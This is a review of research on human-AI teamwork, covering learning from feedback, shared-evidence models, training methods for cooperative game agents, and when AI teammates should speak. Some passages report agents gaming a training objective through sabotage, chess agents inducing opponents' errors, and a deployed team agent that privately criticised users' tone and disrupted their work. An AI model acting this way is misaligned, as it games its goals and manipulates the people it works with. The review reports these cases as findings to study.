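An October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, calls the conclusion of the 2024 analysis "overly pessimistic". It announces a reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised August 2026).

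Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and recorded whether people had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases in which people never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, where people learned the correct answer after a case. Those ten papers supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

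The table gives estimates of Hedges' *g*, with 95 per cent credible intervals, for the human-AI combination against the better partner alone. A positive figure means the combination did better than either partner alone.

| Comparisons | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

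The evidence that feedback matters overall is weak. The Bayes factor is 2.4, meaning the results are 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. The evidence was strong when the AI explained its answers, with a Bayes factor of 21, but feedback made no clear difference when the AI didn't explain them.

It makes sense that explanations and feedback work best together. Suppose an AI calls a hotel review fake because it has too many exclamation marks. A person who learns the right answers may notice that the AI is usually wrong when it gives this reason, and start to ignore the AI when it does. Without feedback, the same explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

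However, the 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers. None of the experiments assigned people at random to get feedback or not, so the experiments that gave it may have had better results for other reasons, such as tasks that made the AI's mistakes easier to spot. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors in the 2024 analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. Any one of those factors is therefore less likely to explain the result, but differences that nobody recorded still could.

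The reanalysis could also understate the benefit of learning, because most experiments reported only an average over all cases, including the early ones. For three experiments, Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case. People moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had useful information for judging it.

Scores with the fixed agent in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen task hardly improved, possibly because people saw every dish they delivered but not which player's choices had helped or hurt the score.

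Gor and colleagues warn that good early results could make people overconfident in an AI over time.

People are also more careful when mistakes are penalised. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions and made sure the AI's advice was wrong. People could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people ask for and follow the advice less, although they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments show how AI can mislead people, but not how often an ordinary AI does.

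### When both partners have the same evidence

Agreement between a person and an AI is less reassuring when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a person has no initial opinion on whether a hotel review is fake. The gushing style makes it three times as likely to be fake as genuine, while the reviewer's long history makes it four times as likely to be genuine as fake. Together, these clues put the odds that the review is fake at 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance, so the person should call it genuine.

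An AI that has read only the text then reports odds of 3 to 1 that the review is fake. Its report is based on the same gushing style the person had already noticed, so the person has learned nothing new. But if the person treats the report as independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 4, a 69 per cent chance that the review is fake. The person then switches from judging the review genuine, which had a 57 per cent chance of being right, to judging it fake, which has a 43 per cent chance.

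Both a worse AI and a much better one would have been harmless here. If a worse AI had detected the gushing style only slightly and reported odds of 1.2 to 1 that the review was fake, the combined odds would have been 3.6 to 4, and the person would still have called the review genuine. A much better AI that also had the reviewer's history would have favoured "genuine", as the person did.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this reasoning into a general model. They call the mistake correlation neglect. Suppose the person's evidence has strength 1, the AI's has strength *a*, and the person already has a share λ of the AI's evidence. If the person gives the AI's report full weight and ignores the overlap, the chance of a right yes-or-no decision is:

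Φ( (1 + *a*) / √(2(1 + *a* + 2*a*λ)) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 2*a*λ is the penalty for double counting. With no AI (*a* = 0), the person is right 76 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the AI's evidence is shared with the person, an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time on its own (*a* = 0.3) lowers this to 75 per cent. The AI has to be right about 74 per cent of the time on its own (*a* = 0.8) to bring the person back to 76 per cent, and only a more accurate AI raises the person's accuracy above that.

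The harm in this example is small, and the AI that causes it is a worse judge than the person. In the model for yes-or-no decisions, when people ignore the overlap completely, an AI causes harm only if it is a worse judge than the person. The main result, that a stronger AI can make a team less accurate, therefore applies to improvements in an AI that is still weaker than its partner. Zewe (2026) writes in the MIT News article *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* that even the most capable AI will not help someone who doesn't realise it is telling them what they already know. In the model, that is true only if the AI has nothing new to add.

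Double counting shared evidence is more harmful when people have to give an estimate, such as a house price, because it makes them too sure of an extreme value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier model that measures the squared error of such estimates. Suppose a guess with no evidence has an average squared error of 1, and the person and the AI each have an error of 0.5 alone. If 90 per cent of their evidence is shared and the person ignores this, their combined estimate has an error of 0.53, which is worse than either alone. If none of the evidence is shared, the error is 0.33.

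Kong and colleagues also applied their model to data on people who answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent. People with GPT-4o were right 85 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88 per cent. People with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, did about as well as that model alone.

The main problem in these data, rather than double counting, was that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The model predicts harm from overlap between people's evidence and the AI's only when the overlap exceeds 50 per cent for people who trust the AI fully, or about 86 per cent for people who trust it as little as these did. The estimated overlap was 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, so the data don't show that shared evidence made anyone worse off. The trivia teams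 that stopped looking for a better answer once an agent had repeated their mistake are a more suggestive example of such harm.

In a simulation, a rule for deciding when to follow GPT-4o would have raised people's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. For Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the people who worked with it, probably because they could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning. More trust is therefore useful mainly when the AI is strong.

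The overlap also affects which AI makes the best partner. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports research by Moehring in which a slightly weaker AI can improve a team more if it relies on different information from the person. In Kong and colleagues' formula, an AI that is right 74 per cent of the time and shares 90 per cent of its evidence with the person leaves the person at 76 per cent accuracy, whereas one that is right 71 per cent of the time and shares none raises the person to 81 per cent.

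### Work that people can discard

In a loosely coupled task, people and AI can work separately and combine the results later. If a person's own idea is worth 5 points and an AI's idea is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8, a person who can recognise the better idea gets 6.5 points on average. In a tightly coupled task, each partner's action immediately changes what the other can do, so a cook who has already bumped into an AI agent can't discard the agent's move.

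*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment on loosely coupled work at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the quality of the proposals.

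| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

At Procter & Gamble, a person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. In the Super Mario experiment, the closest comparison, replacing a person with a better player instead lowered a pair's score by 8 per cent at first. The AI at Procter & Gamble also gave people some of the benefit of a colleague's expertise. Without it, researchers tended to propose more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, while people with AI produced a better balance of the two.

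The effect of giving AI to pairs is less certain. Proposals from pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those from pairs without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.4. Adding a second person raised scores by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it. This suggests that an AI and a colleague provide some of the same help, although, judging by the published standard errors, the difference between these two gains could also be due to chance (p of about 0.17).

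The AI groups also had an hour of training on the tool, so the results reflect the combined effect of AI and training. Their proposals were much longer, which may have impressed the raters.

Coupling is a plausible reason why the AI helped at Procter & Gamble and did harm in Super Mario Party, but the experiments differ in many other ways. People at Procter & Gamble spent a day writing with a language model, while the Super Mario players ran a series of one-minute races with a game character. The Super Mario pairs had also practised with their original partners, whereas the Procter & Gamble pairs were new that day. A direct test would use the same people, AI and task, and vary only whether partners have to act at the same time.

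### Knowing that the partner is an AI

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one person, who still received the winnings. In the open version, the other player made one choice in case their partner decided and another in case ChatGPT did.

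| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Choose the joint option in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common answer in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split. People offered about 6 per cent less when the other player was ChatGPT.

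The Stag Hunt and the coordination game are the most relevant to teamwork because both players do best if they coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, they earn the most if both choose the joint option, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. A player who doubts their partner may therefore choose the safe option, even though both want the same result.

Much of this caution was mistaken. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ChatGPT usually made cooperative choices, except in the coordination game, where it rarely picked the most popular answer. The experiment studied one-off decisions between strangers, so players had little chance to learn how ChatGPT tended to play. By contrast, trust in the supposed AI on the spacecraft rose over three sessions.

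In another version, people did not know whether the partner or ChatGPT would decide. They scored 0.71 on an index of how much their choices contributed to the players' earnings. In the open version, where people knew who would decide, they scored 0.69 when the partner decided and 0.65 when ChatGPT did. People who were unsure therefore behaved as they would towards a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT, which others did 41 per cent of the time.

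The difference between 0.69 and 0.65 may be larger than it would be outside the experiment, because the same person made both choices side by side, which draws attention to the difference between a human and an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* found that what people believed about their partner had little effect in a group game.

Hiding that a teammate is an AI would be difficult in longer work, even if it were acceptable. A separate group of 647 people could not tell ChatGPT's choices from human ones by the choices alone, but could when they also read a short written reason for each. Teammates usually exchange far more than that, and nearly everyone in the advertising experiment recognised the AI agent.

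### How well the evidence supports each factor

| Factor | Direction of the effect | Randomised or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Unclear; people may use an AI worse on hard cases | Inferred within studies |
| Interdependence | An AI partner seems to do more harm when everyone acts at once | Inferred across studies |
| Human skill | Skilled people gain more or lose less relative to the better partner | Inferred across studies, and within the Super Mario experiment from measured skill |
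| Feedback | Better results, mainly when the AI also explains its answers | Inferred across studies |
| Practice | Super Mario pairs caught up with unchanged pairs within six rounds | Randomised AI, but not the amount of practice |
| Knowing the partner is an AI | Less trust and cooperation in one-off games | Tested within a study: the same people chose for both partners, and researchers randomised disclosure |
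| Number of humans | A second person may add less to quality when AI is available | Randomised within the Procter & Gamble experiment, but the difference could be chance |
| Number of humans | People may talk more in a pair with an AI and less in a larger team | Inferred across studies |
| Shared evidence | Less benefit from the AI, and sometimes harm | Predicted by a mathematical model |

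## How can an agent be trained so that people can work with it?

People work better with an agent that has trained with many kinds of partner than with one that has trained only with copies of itself. Developers have also taught agents several conventions, made them allow for a weaker partner, and let people set the agent's role. People don't always choose the partner that scores best. In the clearest comparison, though, a small change made an agent far more popular, and the team scored almost as many points as before.

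### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained several agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved copies of each agent at several stages of training, which gave them bad, middling and good players. Then they froze these copies and trained a new agent to get the highest average score when playing with them.

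Suppose half the copies circulate clockwise in the ring-shaped kitchen and half anticlockwise. A pair serves ten soups if both go the same way and none otherwise. An agent that always goes clockwise averages five soups. An agent that waits to see which way its partner turns might lose one soup to the delay and so average nine. Training with the mixed collection therefore favours an agent that watches its partner.

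In Overcooked, the new agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it to all of these agents, although it was trained without recordings of human games. Hecate He (2021), reporting on the work for an AI news site, writes that the most helpful source of variation was the copies from earlier in training. These copies probably prepare the agent for partners who hesitate or put things in the wrong place.

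Beginners are less useful as training partners in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with their own version of the method, in which a third of the partners were untrained. They suspect that games with those partners were wasted in this kitchen, since the agent could not score whatever it did. An agent trained with a model of human play did better there.

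Training partners can also have varied habits but all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained only for score all make onion soup, so the new agent never trains with one that wants tomato soup, and it spoils the plan of a person who does. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead trained a model to generate new partners and adjusted that model using a small amount of human play.

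### Varying the kitchen too

An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise its layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes Cross-Environment Co-Play, a method that varies the partners and the kitchen together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained partners by self-play in computer-generated kitchens, where the positions of the onions, pots and serving hatch varied. They saved six of these agents at early, middle and late stages of training, then trained a new agent with them in equally varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. The partner's next move changes the kitchen, so the agent has to anticipate that move to predict well.

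The 73 participants each played in either the ring kitchen or Counter Circuit. They played one short game with an agent from each of six training methods, in random order. Teams scored significantly higher with the new agent than with any of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The new agent had never trained in the kitchen used for the test, although four of the other five had.

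The prediction task seems to have contributed to its advantage, since agents trained without the task coordinated worse with one another. An unusually varied set of partners probably doesn't explain the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners behaved in the same situation, their method's partners varied less on average than those of the three rival methods they checked. Varied settings weren't enough by themselves either. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, an agent trained in varied settings but only with copies of itself scored about half as much when both the partner and the setting were new.

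The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in the ring kitchen, it held an onion while the nearest pot contained one onion and another pot contained two. With a well-trained partner, it usually put the onion in the nearest pot, apparently because it expected the partner to add the third. With a less trained partner, it tended to go to the other pot and complete a soup itself. These partners were other agents, but the agent's estimates of people's skill also loosely matched the experience those people reported.

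### Finding conventions that clash

Two cooks who divide the work the same way can cooperate even if they walk different routes, so training an agent with both adds little. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* presents CoMeDi, a method that counts two conventions as different only if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other.

If self-play finds A first in the earlier two-option game (10 points for matching on A, 8 for matching on B, nothing for a mismatch), training can find a second convention by scoring each candidate on its points with a copy of itself minus its points with an A player. Another A player gets 10 − 10 = 0 and a B player gets 8 − 0 = 8, so training finds B even though matching on B scores fewer points in the game.

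However, the subtraction also rewards sabotage. A candidate could start each game by putting a plate in an odd place, then stop working unless its partner picks the plate up, which only its own copy would know to do. It can play A perfectly with its copy but score nothing with an ordinary A player, so its value is 10 − 0 = 10, more than that of an honest B player.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, who developed CoMeDi, prevent this with mixed games, in which the candidate's partner at first switches at random between a copy of the candidate and a player from the other convention. At an unannounced moment, the copy becomes the partner for the rest of the game, and the candidate earns whatever the pair scores from then on. The candidate therefore loses points if it stops working after a failed signal. In a simulated balance-beam game, stepping off the beam ended the game with a large penalty. Agents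 trained without mixed games stepped off in 16 per cent of games with a player from the other convention, while agents trained with a suitable weight on mixed games never did. When the weight was too high, the second convention was identical to the first in 24 per cent of games.

The researchers then trained one agent to handle eight conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring kitchen it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without the mixed games and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25, only just significantly lower than with the agent (p = 0.045).

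The self-play agent scored lowest even though it used the convention that people followed most often. Of the situations that clearly belonged to one convention, half matched this one, and 20 of the 25 people followed it more than any other. But nobody kept to a single convention throughout, so an agent that knew only the most common one would still have failed whenever a person departed from it. The figures may overstate how common that convention is, because people may have picked it up from the agent while playing.

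### When the best chess move is the wrong one

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied strong chess programs that share a side with a much weaker one. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human play, set to play at about the 20th percentile of players on a large chess website. The opposing side paired an identical Maia with Leela, a program far stronger than any human.

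The researchers used two versions of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner is always the brain, which names the type of piece to move.

The best move for an expert can leave a weaker partner in trouble. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a strong or a weak partner plays the team's next move. A daring move now gives the team a 90 per cent chance of winning if the next player finds the only good follow-up, and 40 per cent otherwise. The strong partner always finds it, but the weak one finds it one time in five, so the team's chance is 50 per cent when the weak partner plays next. Averaged over the coin flip, the daring move gives the team a (90 + 50)/2 = 70 per cent chance. A quiet move gives 75 per cent if the strong partner plays next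 and 70 per cent if the weak one does, which averages to 72.5 per cent. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described making the same kind of choice as the brain in hand-and-brain chess, picking weaker moves that suit his partner.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent that allow for the partner:

- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of positions and likely moves.
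- The expector looks a move or two ahead and averages over who might play and what they would do.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with extra training in games where it shares a side with Maia.

All three agents beat Leela's teams in both versions. The expector did best in the tag-team games, winning 66.5 per cent of the points (a draw counts as half a win), and the tree agent did best in hand-and-brain, winning about 60 per cent. In ordinary chess against Leela, the expector won only 14 per cent of the points and the tree agent less than 1 per cent.

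In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the expector's weaker partner, Maia, lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21. That 0.84-point difference between the partners was four times the 0.21-point difference between the expector and Leela.

Part of that gap came from the agents setting traps for the weak player on the other side, which wouldn't help in a kitchen task with no opponent. In hand-and-brain, the tree agent's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than they would have been without it, and the agent seems to have won by inducing errors in the opposing team. The expector's results are therefore better evidence that an agent can learn to be helpful.

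The partners were all engines, so the experiment doesn't show that people would benefit. The closest test to human partners used 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate a particular human player. An expector with only a general model of players at that level still won a median of 53.3 per cent of the points. Agents trained to suit Maia lost their advantage with a different kind of weak engine, so a partner's style matters as well as its strength. Real people would complicate matters further, because they can learn from the agent during a game or misjudge why it played a quiet move.

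### Working in steps that people recognise

People who cook together think in terms of jobs, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, rather than individual steps. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built an agent that also works in terms of jobs. It has two parts: a manager that chooses from a list of 12 jobs, one of which is left undefined, and a worker that decides how to move.

The worker trains separately, with a reward of 1 for completing the assigned job and a penalty of 1 for doing something else. It earns no reward for its partner's actions, so training doesn't encourage quirks such as holding an onion until the partner stands on a certain square. The manager's reward depends on the number of soups served, but the manager can't control individual steps.

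In online games across all five standard kitchens, 47 people compared this agent with an ordinary one that had trained with a model of human play. Another 24 people compared two agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, one with the manager and worker and one without. In both comparisons, the agents with a manager and worker scored at least 18 per cent more, and people found them easier to understand and chose them 58 and 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired each agent with a copy of itself, the ordinary agents averaged about 10 points and the agents with a manager and worker averaged more than 110.

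The agents trained with a model of human play got better ratings than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, even though they generally scored lower. Human-like habits may make an agent more pleasant to work with. But the ratings are hard to compare because different people rated the two kinds of agent, and each person judged an agent against one particular alternative.

### Letting people set the agent's role

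An agent can also let the person decide which jobs it does. Before each training game in *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), the computer randomly set the extra reward or penalty the agent would get for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. The agent could see these settings. Suppose each delivered soup earns both cooks 1 point and the setting for delivery is −1. The agent gets nothing for delivering a soup itself but still gets 1 when its partner does, so it learns to leave the serving to the partner. After training, people can choose the settings themselves to control what the agent does.

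The agent trained with copies that had different settings, so the changing instructions also gave it varied partners. In a first experiment with 59 people, the controls were hidden and set to neutral. The agent still scored higher than a self-play agent in all of the five kitchens except Forced Coordination.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three agents: one whose settings they could choose, one with fixed settings on display and one with hidden settings. After adjustment for the score, the agent people could control was rated 1.6 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale. These differences are slightly larger than the effect of serving one more soup, which raised each rating by about 1.2 points. People were also most likely to choose the agent they could control for the last round.

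The agent was no more predictable when people could control its settings than when they could only see them. A developer who only wants people to know what to expect could therefore display the agent's role without making it adjustable. When people had chosen the settings themselves, their ratings depended more on whether the agent seemed to follow those settings.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a preference for a predictable partner over a higher score. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations, so many probably didn't know which scored best, and a clear division of work is a sensible choice without that knowledge.

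### Deciding who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the unwritten rules people use when their paths cross. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each could change only their speed. Both started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. The first to cross gained 50 points, while a collision wiped out both scores and cost the driver 100 points and the pedestrian 150. The game is only partly cooperative because both players want to go first.

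From 3,456 games between 96 people, the researchers identified three features of smooth crossings:

- **The outcome becomes clear early.** They measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. If "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one of them has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it falls to 0.57.
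- **One player yields while the other goes.** Trouble comes when both press ahead or both hold back.
- **The player with the advantage usually goes first.** The advantage may be a higher speed, a shorter distance or a smaller penalty for a collision.

They wrote these principles into instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow for a game that lasts about six seconds, so they trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions and tested that network with 24 new people. Pairs made up of a person and this agent scored nearly four times as high as pairs whose agent was given only the rules of the game, and 43 per cent higher than pairs of people.

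The fourfold figure is large partly because the plain agent did badly. Judging by the published percentages, its games averaged a combined score of about 30 points, compared with about 84 for two people. The fairer comparison is with an agent told to put avoiding collisions first, which the new agent beat by 12 per cent. The published percentages also imply that people playing with the new agent scored more than it did, about 68 points to its 52. People playing each other averaged about 42 each.

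Agents trained to imitate the recorded games did worse in simulated games, and the worst of these was the one trained only on the smoothest crossings. Yang, Liu and colleagues think this is because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

### The best-scoring partner and the preferred one

Mayer and colleagues compare score and preference most directly. In their game, a person and an agent caught moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15, and chose a favourite each time. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they tried.

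| Agent | What it does | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the most valuable catches and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Does the same but leaves the targets the person is heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between catches about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
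| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

When there were few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, but people liked it least and liked the Bottom-Feeder most. The Omit agent came close to the best in both score and popularity. Its teams scored almost as much as the Ignorant agent's when there were few targets and slightly, but not significantly, more when there were many.

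People's choice of agent depended little on their own score or the agent's score alone, but they preferred agents whose score was close to their own. They disliked scoring below the agent more than scoring above it. With few targets, people also avoided agents that caught targets people had already picked. With many targets, the Bottom-Feeder agent no longer appealed to them, perhaps because they could see it chasing low-value targets while valuable ones went uncaught.

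Every participant received $5 whatever the team scored, so choosing a weaker partner didn't reduce their pay. People paid by results might have been more forgiving of the Ignorant agent. The Omit agent also had an advantage that few real teammates have, since each click identified exactly which target the person wanted. An agent that had to guess would sometimes leave targets that nobody was going to catch.

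### What an agent gives up to be readable

In the chess research, an agent's moves are interpretable if a weaker partner can follow them up well. How much the team gains or loses from such moves depends on how often the weak partner plays next. In the earlier example, the daring move is worth 15 percentage points more than the quiet one when the strong partner plays next, but 20 points less when the weak partner does. The quiet move is better only if the weak partner plays next more than 15/35 (about 43 per cent) of the time. An agent that avoided daring moves in every position would waste much of its strength in a game where its partner rarely moved.

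The same reasoning applies outside chess. An agent can use the most efficient method for the parts of a job that nobody else will touch and a more familiar one for the parts a person will have to continue, provided it knows which parts are which.

An agent that adapts to people can also keep the team on a worse plan, such as B in the two-option game. Training agents to influence people is meant to avoid this, but steering people raises problems of consent. A weaker agent that people like better is also harder to justify when the result affects someone outside the team, such as a patient.

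Making an agent easier to work with sometimes sacrifices little performance. In Hanabi, the learned agents that people rated highest also scored well when playing with people, and the structured cooking agents were both easier to understand and better at the task.

An agent designed for a weak partner may also do badly with a stronger one. Hamade and colleagues designed some agents to work with the weak Maia and others to work with a much stronger version, then swapped their partners. The agents designed for the stronger partner still worked with the weaker one, but those designed for the weaker partner didn't always work with the stronger one. The researchers think that agents used to weak players took more risks to exploit mistakes, which backfired when better players didn't make them. If this holds for people, a developer who doesn't know how skilled the users will be should err toward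 overestimating their skill.

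## When should an AI teammate speak, and what should its team practise?

An AI teammate should speak when its message saves someone work and that person has time to read it. Letting a silent agent speak doesn't reliably help. In one fast-paced kitchen game, teams scored highest when nobody could send messages. Training may help more, though few trials have tested it. In one, teams did better after practising with a teammate presented as an AI that shared information before anyone asked.

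### Giving a silent agent a voice

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* tested messages with 68 people and agents that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One person and one agent made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen, with a time limit on each order. Messages should have been useful because the three kinds of burger shared ingredients, so a single action rarely revealed which one a cook was making.

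The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four messaging rules. Everyone played three games with each of two agents. One agent kept an updated description of the person's habits and plans and used it to choose its actions. The table gives the average of people's best scores.

| Who could send messages | Agent without a description of the person | Agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
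| Person only | 176 | 169 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

The researchers call the effect of messaging significant but give no test result for it. The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 15 points, less than the 20 points for one beef burger. With 16 to 18 people in each group and scores this spread out, a gap of that size is of borderline statistical significance. The results are better evidence that messages failed to help than that they did harm.

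Sending messages was awkward because people moved their cook with the keyboard but had to click a button with the mouse to send one. Most sent fewer than one per game, so writing them can't have taken much time. The agent's messages were under ten words, but people found them hard to follow while cooking, and some noticed that the agent's actions didn't match what it said. The messages people found useful were about what the agent was already doing, which kept them from doing it too.

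People seem to have judged whether the agent understood them mainly by what it did. They agreed more with "I feel the agent understands me" when it kept a description of them, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the group without messages, the average rose from 3.4 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. However, in the group where only people could send messages, the published average fell from 4.0 to 3.6. Across all four groups, the published averages rose by less than 0.1 points, too little to match the reported effect. Two columns in the table may have been swapped, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone checks.

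### Showing what the agent thinks

An agent can also display its beliefs instead of sending messages. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) studied 279 people who each walked to one of four stations while an agent worked out where they were going and fetched the right tool. Some people always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, some could press a button to see this, and the rest never saw it. The three groups needed about the same number of steps (p = 0.97), and their satisfaction didn't differ significantly.

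The display may have added little because people could already make their goal clear by moving. When a person stepped away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. If two stations were equally likely, one step away from the first raised the second's probability to 95.2 per cent, just above the 95 per cent threshold at which the agent committed.

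People's written answers suggest the display did change how they thought about the agent. About half of those who always saw it described trying to influence the agent, while 36 per cent of those who never saw it were confused by the agent's behaviour. ChatGPT sorted these answers and one researcher checked the results, so the percentages are rough.

Telling people what an agent is good at may be more useful than showing them its current beliefs. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a task where people predicted incomes with an AI's help. Information about the AI's performance improved people's results, and explanations of its strengths and weaknesses helped them judge how far to trust it. But predicting incomes doesn't require people to coordinate their movements with the AI.

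### Choosing the moment

Programming has natural breaks, which makes it a good setting for studying when an agent should interrupt. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions on which a coding agent offered help unprompted. Programmers engaged with 53 per cent of these offers and ignored or missed 35 per cent, while 12 per cent disrupted their work. That is 4.4 useful offers for each disruption. If ignored or missed offers did no harm, the agent helped overall as long as a disruption did less than 4.4 times as much harm as a useful offer did good.

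The agent did best when it spoke between subtasks. The exception was the end of a block of code, which came so often that the agent spoke too much. A pause in typing was also a poor cue, because the programmer might be thinking. People preferred to try a problem first and then ask for help themselves.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) found a similar pattern over five days of ordinary work. Programmers engaged with 52 per cent of the offers that followed a commit (saving a finished set of changes), but only 31 per cent of those that came just after they had declined an edit by the AI. Engagement after commits held steady, but the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to eight. The programmers who found the offers annoying may have been the ones who stopped.

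How often an AI teammate speaks matters as well as when. In *Need Help?* (2024), programmers tended to pass more tests with assistants that made unprompted suggestions than with one that waited for questions, but too many suggestions distracted them.

### Interrupting a whole team

Finding a good moment to interrupt a whole team is harder, because its members are rarely all free at once. Google researchers studied this in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 teams at a large technology company used an AI called Team Agent over five months. It could post in group chats, comment on documents, report bugs and message people privately without being asked. It produced more than 11,000 of the roughly 41,000 turns in its conversations with the teams. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

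Some of the AI's unprompted actions helped. It found a design document that a team had lost track of in its chat a month earlier, and it persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move their discussion elsewhere. But it also mistook differences between old and new versions of documents for errors, and left so many comments that developers lost part of a morning dealing with them. When colleagues had a lively debate, it proposed a meeting that they didn't want and had to turn down.

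The agent also changed how people used the chat. It privately criticised some people's tone, and one of them then felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Others moved sensitive conversations to chats the agent couldn't see. One person said colleagues had stopped answering requests for help once the agent replied, because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem. An unhelpful reply from the agent can therefore be worse than no reply, because it may stop colleagues from offering useful help.

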